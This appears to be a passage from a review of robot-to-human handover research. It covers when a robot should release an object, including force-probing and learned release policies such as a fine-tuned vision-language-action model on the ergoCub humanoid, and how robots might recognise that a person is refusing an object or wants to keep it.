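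The robot uses only the past second of readings, so while it moves in one direction, its uncertainty about the other grows again. It therefore tends to alternate between up and down until it detects a firm grasp. Some vertical movement is normal in a handover. *A Human-Inspired Controller for Fluid Human-Robot Handovers* (Medina, Duvallet and colleagues) found in recordings of 25 handovers between people that givers lowered their hands and receivers raised theirs as the weight passed between them.

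### Testing the method on 12 people

Li and colleagues compared the probing robot with two simpler ones. One used a force rule and let go when the person's force in any direction exceeded 1 N. The other used the load-share rule with a threshold of 80% of the weight and a minimum of 0.5 N. All three used the same arm, gripper and camera, but the two simpler robots stopped moving once they detected contact.

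Twelve participants each took ten objects from each robot, for 120 handovers per method. The researchers drew the objects from a set of 30 rigid household items, based on a standard collection for robotics research and a list of things that people with the motor neurone disease ALS would want a robot to fetch. They left out soft, very heavy and very small items. The order of objects and methods was random, and the robot began each handover from a different position.

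Participants wore blindfolds so that they could not easily compensate for the robot's mistakes. The researchers told them what the object was and when the trial began, and guided them by voice if their hand moved out of the robot's range. They also asked participants to grasp the object and not to move too quickly or forcefully afterwards.

A handover counted as a success if the person had a firm grasp at the moment of release. Three independent experts judged this from video without being told which method the robot was using, and the majority decided. Their agreement was good, at 0.80 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. However, the experts could have guessed the method if the probing movements were visible in the videos.

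| | Probing | Force rule | Load-share rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful handovers | 117 of 120 (97.5%) | 81 of 120 (67.5%) | 78 of 120 (65.0%) |
| Workload, 0 to 100 (lower is better) | 34.6 | 28.9 | 39.3 |
| Usability, 0 to 100 (higher is better) | 63.5 | 67.9 | 56.5 |

The probing robot failed in only three handovers. Even with a sample of this size, the difference from the other two is far too large to be due to chance.

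When the force rule failed, it was mostly because the robot let go too early, often almost as soon as the object touched the person's hand. One participant wrote that the robot released a bottle of bleach "too quickly for me to catch". A 1 N threshold is in the range that users preferred in the experiments by Hendrich and colleagues, but those users were deliberately taking the object. In this study, the first contact was often just the person feeling for the object.

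Under the load-share rule, the robot released light objects too early, such as a toothbrush and a pill box that one participant had not yet gripped well. With heavy objects, people often held on without lifting hard, so the robot never let go. Another participant wrote that some bulky objects "cannot be taken from the robot arm even after several attempts". Several participants found this robot inconsistent, understandably, since they could not tell that its threshold changed with the weight.

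The comparison may exaggerate the advantage of probing in everyday use. People who can't see an object bump into it while they feel for a good hold. The robot in *Compliant Blind Handover Control for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ferrari, Pupa and Secchi, 2024) is designed to hand tools to workers who are facing away from it, so its training data includes simulated accidental knocks. A sighted person who reaches straight for the handle would probably trigger fewer early releases. The result applies more directly to blind people and to mechanics under cars, whom Li and colleagues also had in mind.

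Li and colleagues also used the load-share rule as a substitute for a better controller, proportional release, because their gripper could not loosen its hold in proportion to the load. They cite Medina and colleagues as evidence that a threshold succeeds just as often, but that study tested each controller in only four handovers, with one person and one bottle. In those handovers, the threshold version took longer and produced higher forces between robot and person. Four handovers are too few to show that the two controllers are equally reliable, so the 65.0% should not be taken as the success rate of proportional release.

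### Why people rated the less reliable robot higher

The force-rule robot released the object without a firm grasp in almost a third of its handovers, yet it had the best average scores for workload and usability. The workload questionnaire covers things like effort, time pressure and frustration. Taking an object from a robot that lets go at a touch requires little effort, and a dropped object in a laboratory has no consequences for the participant. The same people might have rated the robot differently if a drop could have hurt them, for example by spilling hot tea on them.

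Li and colleagues consider the scores of the three methods comparable, since they differ by only about ten points. A score of 68 on the usability scale is a common benchmark for average, so none of the three methods did especially well. The scores don't show that people prefer probing, although the written comments about its reliability were mostly favourable. One participant said that the robot "always waited until I can steadily hold the object".

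Another complained that it sometimes "takes too long to check". It's hard to know how serious this problem is, because Li and colleagues report no handover times and ignore delay when judging whether a handover succeeded. They acknowledge that probing may slightly prolong the handover. Two people usually complete the physical transfer in about half a second, so even one extra second would be noticeable, and it may not be worth the wait for an object like a napkin.

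### Sideways pushes and soft objects

Li and colleagues point out that the robot can mistake a strong sideways push for a grasp. If someone presses a flat palm against the side of a glass, friction between the palm and the glass resists movement both up and down. With a friction coefficient of 0.5, a push of 5 N can produce up to 2.5 N of friction in either direction. That is enough to reach all three targets for a glass weighing 4 N, so the robot could let go when the person is pushing the glass away.

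If the robot also moved the glass sideways, it might be able to tell a grasp from a flat palm, which resists movement towards the person but not away from them. Li and colleagues used only vertical movements because a pilot study with four people suggested that these were enough. A camera could also check for fingers on the far side of the glass, as in the system that Mohandes and colleagues built, but this would not help if the person had wrapped their fingers round the glass before pushing it away.

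The method can fail in the other direction if a person supports an object from below. Someone who takes a plate on an open palm can carry all of its weight, but doesn't resist when the robot lifts it. By this test they don't have a firm grasp, so the robot would keep holding the plate. They would have to put a thumb over the rim to pass the test, and a robot that can speak could tell them so.

The method does not cover soft objects. When the robot moves a rigid bottle, the person's hand feels the movement straight away. A folded towel or a bag of bread bends instead, so the robot may measure little resistance even if the person is holding on tightly, and it might never let go. A lower threshold would let the robot respond to weaker forces, but noise and light touches would also be more likely to trigger a release.

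The instruction not to move forcefully after grasping also made the robot's task easier. The model treats the force on the object as a result of the robot's own movement. If an impatient person shakes or jerks the object, some of the force comes from the person instead, and the estimated slopes could be too high or too low.

### Holding an object without wanting it

Every participant had agreed to receive the objects, so the trial contains no refusals. The probing robot is good at detecting that a person can hold an object, but it cannot detect whether they are trying to take it. It would respond the same way to someone who was only keeping the object steady.

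Researchers disagree about what a robot should do when a person has grasped the object but isn't pulling on it. In one of the tests that Marra and colleagues designed, the participant grasps a box without pulling, and the robot is supposed to keep holding. The robot that Li and colleagues built would let go as soon as it was confident of the grasp. That is right if the person is politely waiting for the robot to let go, but not if he is on the phone and only steadying his tea.

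Probing can also cause a person to grasp the object. Someone who feels a cup move against their fingers may close their hand to keep the cup from spilling, and the robot will then detect a firm grasp that its own probing caused. This is another reason for the robot to determine whether the person wants the cup before it starts probing.

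## Can a robot learn from demonstrations when to let go?

Most release methods described so far need an engineer to decide in advance what should open the gripper, such as a pull of 1 N. A robot can instead learn when to let go from people's ratings of its handovers, recordings of handovers, or demonstrations in which a person controls the robot. Roboticists call the resulting program, which turns sensor readings into actions, a policy. What it learns depends heavily on how the people in the training data behaved. If they all wanted the object, the robot can learn to release it smoothly but has no examples of people who didn't want it.

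### Learning from ratings

Kupcsik, Hsu and Lee (2016), in *Learning Dynamic Robot-to-Human Object Handover from Human Feedback*, had people teach a robot arm by judging how it handed them a 1.5-litre bottle of water. After each handover, the person either scored it from 1 to 10 or compared it with another one. Software used these judgements to estimate a hidden score for every possible setting of the controller, including settings that the robot had not tried. For comparisons, it assumed that

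probability of preferring A to B = Φ((score of A − score of B) / (√2 × σ)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ measures how inconsistent people's judgements are. If σ is 1 and A scores one point more than B, people should prefer A about 76% of the time. The software can therefore learn from judgements that sometimes contradict each other.

The robot adjusted seven settings, including how stiff its arm was and how its fingers responded to the load. It first updated them after 40 handovers, then after every 10. The researchers repeated the whole process five times, and the average estimated score rose from 6.8 to about 8.

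Before learning, the robot's fingers started to move when the person carried half of the bottle's weight. Afterwards, they started to move only when the person carried 80%, and later still if the person's hand arrived quickly. The handovers were still quick. When the person was not moving past the robot, the best-rated handovers took 0.4 to 0.6 seconds, while the ones people disliked typically took 1 to 2 seconds. The robot also learned to make its arm slightly stiffer vertically, which shortened the handovers, presumably because the bottle no longer rose with the person's hand and the load on the robot fell sooner.

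Kupcsik and colleagues tested only one bottle with a few people, all of whom were there to take it, so nobody could reward the robot for correctly keeping hold of it. Ratings can also favour a robot that lets go too easily. In the blindfolded trials by Li and colleagues, the robot that released objects at a light touch got the best average scores.

### Learning where to deliver the object

Much recent work uses learning to deliver the object and a simple rule to decide when to release it. *Intent-Handover* (2026), for example, uses speech and images to infer how the person will want to grasp the object. *Adaptive vs. Static Robot-to-Human Handover* adjusts the object's position and angle to the person's hand and their next task.

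In *Learning-based Dynamic Robot-to-Human Handover*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) recorded 1,000 handovers in which the receiver was walking. Their robot finds the recordings most similar to a walking person's path and moves its arm along a weighted average of the human givers' movements. Eight participants rated this robot 4.3 out of 5 for comfort, compared with 3.1 for a robot that delivered the object in a fixed area. The average time from setting off to getting the object fell from 6.9 to 3.2 seconds.

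The robot learned the force threshold for opening the gripper, along with the arm's stiffness, its damping and how far ahead to predict the person's path. It did not learn to recognise a person taking the object, because the gripper opens whenever the outside force exceeds the threshold. After 20 rounds of preference feedback, the software chose a threshold of 7.1, presumably in newtons. This is well above the 1 N or less that users preferred in the experiments by Hendrich and colleagues, but the software could choose only values between 5 and 20. A higher threshold may also suit a moving arm, because the movement makes the force readings noisier.

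Participants preferred the tuned settings to random ones in 29 of 40 comparisons. All four settings changed together, so we can't tell how much the release threshold contributed. Other researchers simply choose a threshold, such as the 3 N pull in *How do Humans take an Object from a Robot* (2025).

### Learning release from recorded forces

The robot that Ferrari and colleagues built for workers facing away from it learned when to let go. The researchers recorded 300 handovers with various objects and grasps, and marked at each moment whether the gripper should open. They then trained a neural network to make this decision from the last second of wrist sensor readings. The recordings gave more than 200,000 training examples, but neighbouring examples shared 98% of their readings, so the training data was much less varied than 200,000 separate examples would be.

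Twenty people then each took three tools from the robot without looking. It made 2 errors in 60 handovers, compared with 16 for a robot that used a force threshold. Errors included drops and failures to let go. The robot that learned from demonstrations also had compliant control, while the other robot's arm was stiff, so some of the improvement may come from the softer arm.

The weight-adaptive network by Khanna and colleagues also learned its release from recordings. The timing is natural because human givers set it, but the receivers were cooperative and the data has no deliberate false starts. A related paper, *Data-driven Grip Force Variation in Robot-Human Handovers* (2023), is about how a robot should reduce its grip once it has decided to let go.

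### Teaching a humanoid to hand over a box

Marra and colleagues included false starts on purpose. They used ergoCub, a humanoid robot that held a box between its two hands. Its policy, a version of NVIDIA's 3-billion-parameter vision-language-action model GR00T N1.5, turned camera images, a written instruction and the robot's state into movements. NVIDIA had already trained the model on data from robots, videos of people and simulations, and the researchers fine-tuned it by training it further on examples of their own task.

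To produce these examples, an operator wearing a virtual-reality headset controlled the robot's hands and head while a participant took the box. Eight participants gave 50 demonstrations each, half with compliant control and half without. In both halves, they worked through five sets of five:

1. They took the box normally.
2. They moved their hands near the box without touching it, then pulled it towards themselves.
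3. They grasped the box and pushed or pulled it in wrong directions before the real pull.
4. They touched it on and off, with forces in arbitrary directions, before the real pull.
5. They combined these patterns at random and finished with a real pull.

The operator also bent and turned the robot's upper body to follow the participant. Without these movements, a policy could learn that any movement of the robot's body means the person is taking the box.

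The fine-tuned policy receives an image from the robot's own camera, the positions of its joints and a summary of the forces on its fingertips. It then plans the next 16 positions of the hands and head, which cover 1.6 seconds. The robot carries out the first eight and plans again. It releases the box by moving its hands apart and has no separate command for letting go.

### Remembering the last second of touch

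The robot touches the box with four fingers of each hand. Each fingertip sensor estimates force in three directions, so the eight fingertips give 24 numbers at any moment. These numbers describe how hard the person is pulling now, but not whether the pull has just started or has lasted a second.

To add this information, Marra and colleagues took the last 64 readings, which cover about 0.9 seconds and contain 1,536 numbers. They trained a separate network, called an autoencoder, to compress these into 24 numbers and then reconstruct the originals as closely as possible. The policy receives the 24 compressed numbers, so its touch input is no larger than before. The training minimised

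0.25 × reconstruction error + 2 × direction error + 1 × change error.

The direction error compares the direction of each reconstructed force with that of the real one. It is 0 if the two point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. The change error does the same for the change in force over eight readings (roughly a tenth of a second). Both ignore forces or changes below 0.2 N, because noise would dominate their direction. These terms penalise a summary that fails to preserve whether the person is pulling the box towards themselves or pushing it away, and whether the pull is growing or fading.

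### Yielding to the pull

The policy plans too slowly to respond smoothly to a sudden pull. Beneath it, a simpler and faster controller lets the robot's hands move with the person. For each hand, it uses the rule

50 × displacement + 40 × speed of displacement = total force on the fingertips,

where displacement is how far the hand has moved from the position that the policy chose.

If these values are in standard units, a steady 4 N pull on one hand would eventually move it 8 cm. It would move about 2 cm in the first 0.2 seconds and almost 7 cm after 1.5 seconds, so the person feels the box start moving towards them before the robot decides to let go.

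But this movement can also mislead the policy. In the demonstrations with compliant control, the robot's hands usually moved towards the participant shortly before the operator opened them. A policy could learn to open the hands whenever they move that way, even if the robot is only bending to follow someone. Fingertip forces help the policy distinguish that bending from movement that should lead to release.

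### How the training labels arose

The participants said aloud when they began a genuine pull, and the operator released the box about one second later. The operator's release movement served as the label because the policy had to imitate it. Mohandes and colleagues had similarly prompted their volunteers, so they knew the right answer for every recording.

Marra and colleagues wanted the delay so that participants could take up the load and the sensors could record the change in force. The delay also helps distinguish a real pull from a tug, because a 0.2-second tug ends long before the operator would have opened the robot's hands. However, the policy learns to copy the delay. In the training data, the release came a mean of 1.33 seconds after the start of the pull, with a median of 1.20 seconds. Human givers are much faster. The pairs that Khanna and colleagues recorded took only about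 half a second for the whole transfer.

With new participants, the best version of the robot had a median delay of 1.70 seconds, half a second longer than in its training data. The planning cycle may explain part of the difference. The robot takes new readings for its policy only every 0.8 seconds, so a pull that starts just after one reading can't affect the plan until the next. The new participants may also have pulled more gradually than people who had practised.

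The researchers did not test how much of the delay comes from the labels. They could test this by moving the operator's release half a second earlier in the recordings and retraining the policy. If the robot then let go sooner, they could check whether it also responded to more tugs.

The announcements may have affected the pulls too. A person who has just said they are pulling will probably pull clearly and steadily, and a policy trained on such pulls may be worse at recognising hesitant ones. One of the later tests used a weak or slow pull, and the full system passed it every time, but those participants also knew they were supposed to take the box.

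### Force history on recorded disturbances

In the first experiment, Marra and colleagues compared two policies that differed only in their touch input. One received the current fingertip forces, and the other the summary of the last 0.9 seconds. The researchers gave both policies ten new recordings full of shakes, taps and pushes in the wrong direction, about six minutes in total. They checked how far apart each policy would have moved the hands, without letting it control a robot, and counted 35 cm as an opening.

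The policy with current forces crossed this threshold 51 times, while the one with force history crossed it 3 times. Before the real release, the current-force policy predicted four false openings longer than 1.5 seconds, and the force-history policy predicted none. In one recording, a person repeatedly pulled the box in the right direction without moving it. The current-force policy predicted a release during several of these pulls, but the force-history policy predicted one only during the last pull, when the person took the box.

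The result is strong evidence that force history prevents false openings, but it is less clear whether the force-history policy also opened the hands when it should have. Marra and colleagues do not say whether the counts include correct openings. If they do, and all ten recordings ended with a real pull, the policy's three openings would mean it missed most of the releases.

A robot that does well on recordings can also do badly with people. The crafting robot by Tian and colleagues judged the timing of its actions correctly about 98% of the time on recordings. When it worked with new participants, an observer rated 37% of its handovers as bad and 46% as good. The robot often mistook someone's gluing or painting movements for a sign that they were ready. It also stopped watching the person once it started to withdraw its arm, so it missed people who still wanted to give it something.

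### Testing the robot with ten new people

For the second experiment, Marra and colleagues recruited ten people who had not taken part in the demonstrations. All of them tried three versions of the robot, in varying order:

- The full system had force history and compliant control.
- The version without touch had compliant control, but its policy received no fingertip forces. The controller beneath the policy still used them to yield.
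- The version without compliant control had force history and a stiff arm. The researchers trained it on the demonstrations recorded with a stiff arm.

Each participant did ten trials with each version, for a total of 100 per version. In five of the ten, the robot was supposed to release the box when the participant took it. These trials included a weak pull and pulls after the robot had bent forward to follow the participant. In the other five, the robot was supposed to hold on for 30 seconds while the participant grasped the box without pulling, tapped it, pushed it in the wrong direction or gave it short tugs. These trials also ended with the participant taking the box.

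| | Full system | Without touch | Without compliant control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct release or hold | 93% | 54% | 82% |
| Released within 2.8 seconds of the pull | 92% | 45% | 80% |
| Median release delay | 1.70 s | 2.35 s | 2.00 s |
| Peak pull before release | 4.07 N | 4.67 N | 4.74 N |
| Satisfaction, out of 7 | 6.2 | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Participants who ranked it first | 9 | 1 | 0 |

The 2.8-second limit is the mean delay in the training demonstrations plus two standard deviations (1.33 + 2 × 0.75 seconds), so a robot that copied the operator's slow releases would usually pass. The 92% result shows that the robot let go about as promptly as the operator, but not that it was as quick as a human giver.

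Touch made the largest difference. When participants grasped the box without pulling, the version without touch correctly held on in only one of ten trials. Its camera showed their hands on the box, as it had before every release in the demonstrations, but the robot had no force readings to show that they weren't pulling.

Compliant control mainly made the handover more comfortable. Participants rated the full system 6.2 out of 7 for smoothness and the stiff version 3.2. When the stiff robot was slow to open its hands, some people pulled the box out of its grasp, and the box fell in 4% of the stiff robot's trials. The other two versions never dropped it. The effect of compliance is slightly harder to isolate than the effect of touch, because the full and stiff versions also learned from different demonstrations.

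The one participant who did not rank the full system first preferred the version without touch, and wrote that its smoothness mattered more to them than reliability. All ten participants rated the full system safest.

### Where the full system failed

The full system made seven mistakes in 100 trials, six of them when it was supposed to hold on. It was right in 98% of the trials that called for a release but only 88% of those that called for a hold. Participants noticed this, and rated it just 5.0 out of 7 for not releasing the box unexpectedly, no better than the stiff version.

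The robot did worst on short, strong pulls, responding correctly in only six of ten trials (60%). With so few trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. In one of the failures, the participant's "short" pull lasted about 2 seconds, far longer than the 0.2-second tugs that the robot had ignored. It filled the robot's entire 0.9-second force history, so the robot had little in the fingertip forces to distinguish it from a real pull.

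In another failure, a participant who was supposed to push the box in the wrong direction pulled it steadily towards themselves instead. The experiment counted both releases as mistakes because, under the script, the robot should have held on. But the robot responded correctly to what these two people did, since it had no way to know from their pulls that they were not supposed to want the box. A human giver might well have let go too.

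### What did the robot learn?

The full system learned to recognise a sustained pull towards the person. It held on through tugs that peaked at the same force as a real pull, so it wasn't just letting go above a certain force. It also wasn't just opening its hands after a set time, because it usually held on through 30 seconds of disturbances, longer than the average demonstration of about 25 seconds.

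A much simpler program might have learned or applied the same rule. For example, an engineer could program a robot to let go if the pull towards the person stays above 2 N for 0.8 seconds, which would also ignore taps, short tugs and pushes in the wrong direction. Marra and colleagues did not compare their policy with a rule of this kind, so their results don't show that the release decision needs a model with 3 billion parameters. The model may be more useful for the rest of the task, such as following a person who moves.

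The results also don't show how much each input contributed. All three versions had a camera, so we can't tell how well the robot would do with touch alone. The live experiment didn't include a version that used current fingertip forces without their history, so the difference between 93% and 54% measures the combined effect of touch and force history. The only evidence for the effect of force history by itself comes from the ten recordings.

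The policy worked with new people, but always with the same box and a two-handed grip. Someone taking a glass from one robotic hand would produce very different fingertip forces. Li and colleagues object to learned release more generally, arguing that a network trained on deliberate pulls becomes specialised to them and so generalises poorly to people who take objects differently. Adding false starts to the demonstrations, as Marra's team did, teaches the robot what to ignore but not the other ways people take things, because all the demonstrations ended with a pull.

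More varied training could address some of these limits. *FM-VLA* (2026) describes a vision-language-action model that uses wrist forces from an entire task instead of the last second. The model was designed for handling objects, not for handovers, but a robot with a similar memory could consider that someone pushed the box away ten seconds earlier. Language could also help. ergoCub's instruction was always "Get the box and pass it to human", so the experiment doesn't show whether the robot would behave differently if told to wait until the person asks for the box.

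Neither change would be enough to teach the robot to tell whether a person is willing to take the box. The participants pulled because the researchers had asked them to, and the operator let go because they had announced the pull. To learn when to take the box back, the robot would need demonstrations that end with a person declining the box and the operator withdrawing it, and none of the 400 demonstrations ended that way.

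## How can a robot tell that a person refuses an object or wants to keep it?

A person can refuse an object with a word or a gesture, or by not responding. If they don't respond, the robot can't easily tell whether they are refusing or haven't noticed the object. A wish to keep an object is just as hard to recognise, because someone who holds on to a cup when the robot tries to take it may want to keep it or may be waiting until the gripper has a firm hold.

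| What the person does | What the robot can observe | What else it could be |
|---|---|---|
| Says no | "No", "not yet", "I'm fine" | An answer to somebody else, or a request to put the object down instead |
| Waves the object away | A flat palm, a sideways sweep of the hand, a shake of the head | A greeting, or a signal to come round the other side |
| Ignores the offer | No look, reply or reach | Not noticing, being busy, not understanding, being unable to reach |
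| Touches the object but leaves the robot to hold it | Steady contact, little load, no pull | Politeness, weak hands, checking whether a cup is hot |
| Changes their mind mid-transfer | The load returns to the robot and the hand opens or withdraws | Adjusting the grip, or surprise at the weight or heat |
| Holds on when the robot tries to take the object back | The object resists when the arm retreats | Caution, stiff fingers, a finger caught in the handle |

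A robot has to interpret even a clear "no". Sarathy and colleagues point out that "no" denies consent if the person never agreed, but revokes consent if they did. The robot should stop in both cases, and if the person says "not yet", it should also come back later. It also has to work out what the person is refusing. A woman who says "no" to a robot holding out a glass of water may not want the water, or may want the robot to put it on the table.

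Sarathy and colleagues also argue that a robot needs a way to interrupt its automatic movements when consent changes. If someone says "actually, no" as the gripper starts to open, the robot should close it again, as long as it still carries most of the glass's weight. If the person already supports the full weight, closing the gripper could pinch their fingers or start a struggle. In that case, the robot should finish letting go and offer to take the glass back.

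### Offering flyers to people who can walk past

Most handover experiments use participants who have agreed to take the object. *A Model of Distributional Handing Interaction for a Mobile Robot* (Shi, Shiomi and colleagues, 2013) instead describes a robot designed to hand flyers to pedestrians, who are "not necessarily cooperative". *Social robots that naturally initiate interaction with people* (Shi, 2017) describes a later version and a longer field experiment.

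Shi began by analysing the first 40 offers made by each of ten people recorded handing out flyers in an Osaka shopping mall. Their success rates ranged from 12.5% to 77.5%. Two coders sorted the offers into four styles.

| Style | Accepted |
|---|---|
| Stay in place and extend the arm early | 21 of 99 (21%) |
| Stay in place and extend the arm when the pedestrian is near | 58 of 176 (33%) |
| Extend the arm, then approach | 5 of 20 (25%) |
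| Approach, and extend the arm when near | 76 of 105 (72%) |

In the most successful style, the giver walked towards the pedestrian from the front left or front right. They held the flyer at waist height until they were close, and finished extending their arm within 0.7 seconds of stopping. In laboratory measurements, three people using this style stopped about 1.3 metres ahead of the pedestrian and 0.7 metres to the side of the pedestrian's path. A few skilled people may have made most of these 105 offers, so something else they did could explain part of the difference in success.

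Shi programmed a 1.2-metre-tall humanoid, Robovie, to use the same style. The robot predicts where a pedestrian will be over the next 15 seconds and looks for a place to meet them, preferably arriving 1.6 seconds early in case the prediction is wrong. It says "Please have a flyer" as its arm begins to move, and holds the flyer at 63% of the pedestrian's height. If they don't take it, the robot keeps facing them until they have walked past or are more than 5 metres away.

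A robot handing out flyers doesn't have to recognise a refusal, because a pedestrian who doesn't want a flyer keeps walking. A person sitting in an armchair can't refuse this way, so a robot that held out a glass until they left could pressure them for a long time.

In the field experiment, Shi compared this robot with a version that stayed in place and extended its arm when a pedestrian came within a metre. Each version worked for 200 minutes. Shi also compared them with 200 minutes of earlier recordings of three human givers with roughly average success rates.

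| | Approaching robot | Stationary robot | Human givers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers per 100 pedestrians | 21 | 17 | 25 |
| Flyers taken per 100 pedestrians | 18 | 12 | 10 |
| Accepted, when the pedestrian had not just seen someone else accept | 77% | 51% | 24% |
| Accepted, when the pedestrian had | 99% | 99% | 68% |

The approaching robot gave out significantly more flyers per pedestrian than either people or the stationary robot. Much of its advantage over people is probably due to novelty, as Shi acknowledges, because few shoppers had encountered a robot before. Novelty can't explain its advantage over the stationary version, because both used the same robot.

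### Better judgement or more persuasion?

A robot could raise its acceptance rate by choosing people who want a flyer, making the flyer easier to take, or pressuring people who don't want it. Only the first of these requires the robot to judge whether a person wants the flyer.

Shi's robot had almost no way to tell whether a person was refusing an object or wanted to keep it. Its software scored each pedestrian by whether the robot could reach them in time, whether they had probably seen someone else accept, and how much the approach would disturb other people. The score did not include the pedestrian's facial expression, gaze or whether their hands were full. Seeing someone else accept predicts acceptance and may also cause it. When humans handed out the flyers, 56% of pedestrians who had just seen someone take one also took one, compared with 32% of those who had seen someone refuse.

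The interviews also suggest that people accepted the flyer for reasons that had little to do with the flyer itself. Shi asked 16 people why they had accepted. Six said that the robot had offered it naturally, four had followed other people, four found the robot interesting and two were impressed by how it behaved. One person said of the robot, "I felt that it really wanted me to take it." The only interviewee who had refused said this was because the flyer was a map of the mall, where they had worked for more than ten years.

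So the higher acceptance rate is mainly evidence that the offer was more effective. A more effective offer isn't necessarily manipulative, because good height and timing also help people who would like a flyer but won't stop for one. To distinguish help from pressure, researchers could count the flyers thrown in the nearest bin. With a robot that serves water, they could count the glasses that people accept but leave full.

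People can also refuse an object because they distrust the giver. In *Too good to be true* (2024), people were more likely to accept a free cookie than a free cookie plus $2. When a physically present robot made the offer, the odds of acceptance were 3.6 times higher for the cookie alone. The paper's explanation is that people suspect bad intentions behind an offer that seems too generous. Similarly, someone who turns down a drink from a robot may be thirsty but wonder who sent it, so the robot should say who did.

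### Recordings of people who ignore the robot or hold on

In *A Multimodal Handover Failure Detection Dataset and Baselines*, Thoduka, Hochgeschwender and colleagues (2024) recorded handovers that fail because of what the person does. They filmed 17 participants in 589 trials with two robots, a Toyota Human Support Robot and a Kinova Gen3 arm. The robot gave the object in about half of the trials and received it in the rest.

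| Outcome | Robot gives | Robot receives |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 86 | 70 |
| The person doesn't reach towards the robot | 67 | 64 |
| The person reaches but doesn't grasp the object | 68 | – |
| The person doesn't release the object | – | 74 |
| The object falls | 76 | 84 |
| Total | 297 | 292 |

For each trial, the dataset contains video from the robot's viewpoint, its joint positions, speeds and efforts, and the forces and torques at its wrist. The Toyota has a wrist sensor, while the researchers calculated the Kinova's wrist forces from its joint torques.

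The researchers trained two kinds of neural network to classify the outcome of each trial. The first, based on a video classifier called I3D, uses 64 frames spread evenly over the trial and the movement between frames. It can combine these with force readings and the gripper's state. The second, MS-TCN, also labels what the person is doing in each frame, such as reaching, withdrawing or dropping the object. This extra task helps because many failures consist of a missing or unexpected action. Adding it to a video-only version raised accuracy from 57.9% to 63.8%.

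The best I3D version used video and force and classified 69.1% of the test trials correctly. The best MS-TCN version also used the gripper state and reached 71.4%. I3D with video alone scored 64.8%, while neither force nor gripper state alone reached 40%. Always answering "the object falls" would be right for 27% of the dataset. Video is essential because a person who ignores the robot exerts no force on the object. Force is more useful when someone won't let go, since the handover may look normal on camera until the robot pulls.

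These scores are too low for a robot to rely on, and everyday conditions could lower them further. One version of MS-TCN, trained only on the Toyota, was 70.1% accurate on new people with the same robot but 56.3% accurate with the Kinova. Both networks also classify a trial only after it has finished, but a robot has to recognise a refusal while it can still respond. Thoduka and colleagues suggest adapting MS-TCN to make predictions during the handover.

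The larger problem is that all the failures were staged. According to *Datasheet for the Handover Failure Detection Dataset*, by Thoduka, Hochgeschwender and colleagues, the participants were robotics students and researchers, and the team told them before each trial how to behave, for example not to let go. A student who has agreed to ignore a robot knows it is there, while a person who ignores one in real use may be asleep, on the phone or annoyed, and each of these looks different. The labels also describe only what people did, not why. "Doesn't reach" covers refusing, not noticing and being unable to move, so even with a perfect classifier, the robot would still have to find out which of these was the reason.

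Researchers stage failures because natural ones are rare. Yamada, Kanda and Tomita found only 47 cases of a robot dropping a leaflet in 72 hours of shopping mall video, as reported in *Qualitative Research of Robot-Helping Behaviors in a Field Trial*. Natural failures can also have causes that researchers would not think to stage. Yamada and colleagues sorted their cases partly by whether visitors had abused the robot beforehand.

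Later work has not solved the problem. In the thesis *Visual Failure Detection in Robotics*, Thoduka (2026) again found that video is essential for the handover recordings and that learning to label actions helps, but concluded that collecting data and training a separate model for every task is impractical. In *RoboVAD*, Dura, Balmuş and Ionescu (2026) list the handover dataset beside their own larger collection of robot-arm mistakes, such as failed grasps and collisions. Methods that did well on familiar tasks and mistakes did much worse when both were new. A robot trained on a few acted refusals could also struggle with a kind of refusal it has never encountered.

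### The diner who picks up a fork

A robot that clears tables has to recognise when a diner wants to keep their plate. Sarathy and colleagues describe a robot waiter that must decide whether to take a customer's plate. Diners often show that they have finished by arranging their knife and fork, pushing the plate away or leaning back as the waiter approaches. They may also stop eating for a while. But a diner can put the cutlery in the "finished" position by accident, or pause to talk. If they then pick up a fork, the robot should leave the plate.

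The fork matters more than the earlier signs because it is more recent and the diner was probably reacting to the waiter's approach. To notice it, the robot has to keep watching the diner, not only the plate, while its arm moves.

Nearby objects can also show that someone wants to keep something. In another of Sarathy and colleagues' examples, a man leaves a bar while his mug still has a little beer in it. A waiter can reasonably clear the mug if the man took all his belongings, but not if he left his bag on the seat, which suggests he is coming back.

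Researchers who build robots that receive objects rarely test what happens when a person decides to keep the object. *Object-Independent Human-to-Robot Handovers using Real Time Robotic Vision* (2020) reports 520 handovers in which four of the system's developers gave food items to a robot. The paper sorts the outcomes into successes, safety stops, failed grasps and failures to detect the object, and has no category for a person who decided to keep the food.

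### How soon should a robot reach for an object?

A robot that reaches out as soon as someone picks up a cup may interrupt a person who only wants to drink from it. If the robot waits too long, someone who wants to hand over the cup has to keep holding it out.

Leusmann, Felder and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Preferred Robot Reaction Times for Human-Robot Handovers*, studied when people want a robot to start reaching. They trained a network to recognise a giver's movements from body posture, using 1,200 handovers between people. Twenty participants then handed one-litre bottles to a robot arm a total of 800 times. A chime signalled when to begin, and the robot started to move after an average of 2.4 to 6.0 seconds, depending on the setting.

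Participants rated each setting from too early to too late. A straight line fitted to the ratings crossed "right time" at 3.38 seconds after the chime. By then, people had usually picked up the bottle and were moving it towards the robot, which needed another 4.6 seconds to reach the handover position. The line accounted for only 28% of the variation in the ratings, so 3.38 seconds is an average for this setup and would not suit everyone.

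The result also depends on the chime. Everyone had been told to hand over the bottle, so a robot that started early could annoy them but could not be wrong about what they wanted. Leusmann and colleagues acknowledge that at home, a robot that reacts earlier will more often mistake other movements for offers. They say that better recognition would need recordings of movements that resemble handovers but aren't, such as lifting a cup to drink, moving it out of the way or showing it to a friend.

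Their experiment also shows why a person might hold on without wanting to keep the object. The robot played a second sound when it closed its gripper, because without the sound participants were unsure when the gripper would close. A giver who can't tell whether the robot has a firm grip has good reason not to let go. The robot could say "I've got it" and then pull very lightly. If the person still holds on, it's much more likely that they want to keep the object, and the robot should open its gripper and leave the object with them.

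### Wait, ask, withdraw or set the object down

When a robot is unsure whether a person wants an object, it can wait, ask, withdraw the object or set it down within reach. None of the experiments above compares these responses, so the argument for each is based mostly on its drawbacks and on what the robot can learn from it.

Waiting is best when the person is probably just busy. *Crafting with a Robot Assistant* (2023) describes the recordings that Tian and colleagues used to train their birdhouse robot. The hidden operator waited before driving the robot up to the participant and again before starting the transfer. When an exchange went in both directions, the operator could also tuck in the arm between the two transfers, which avoids pressuring the person with an outstretched arm.

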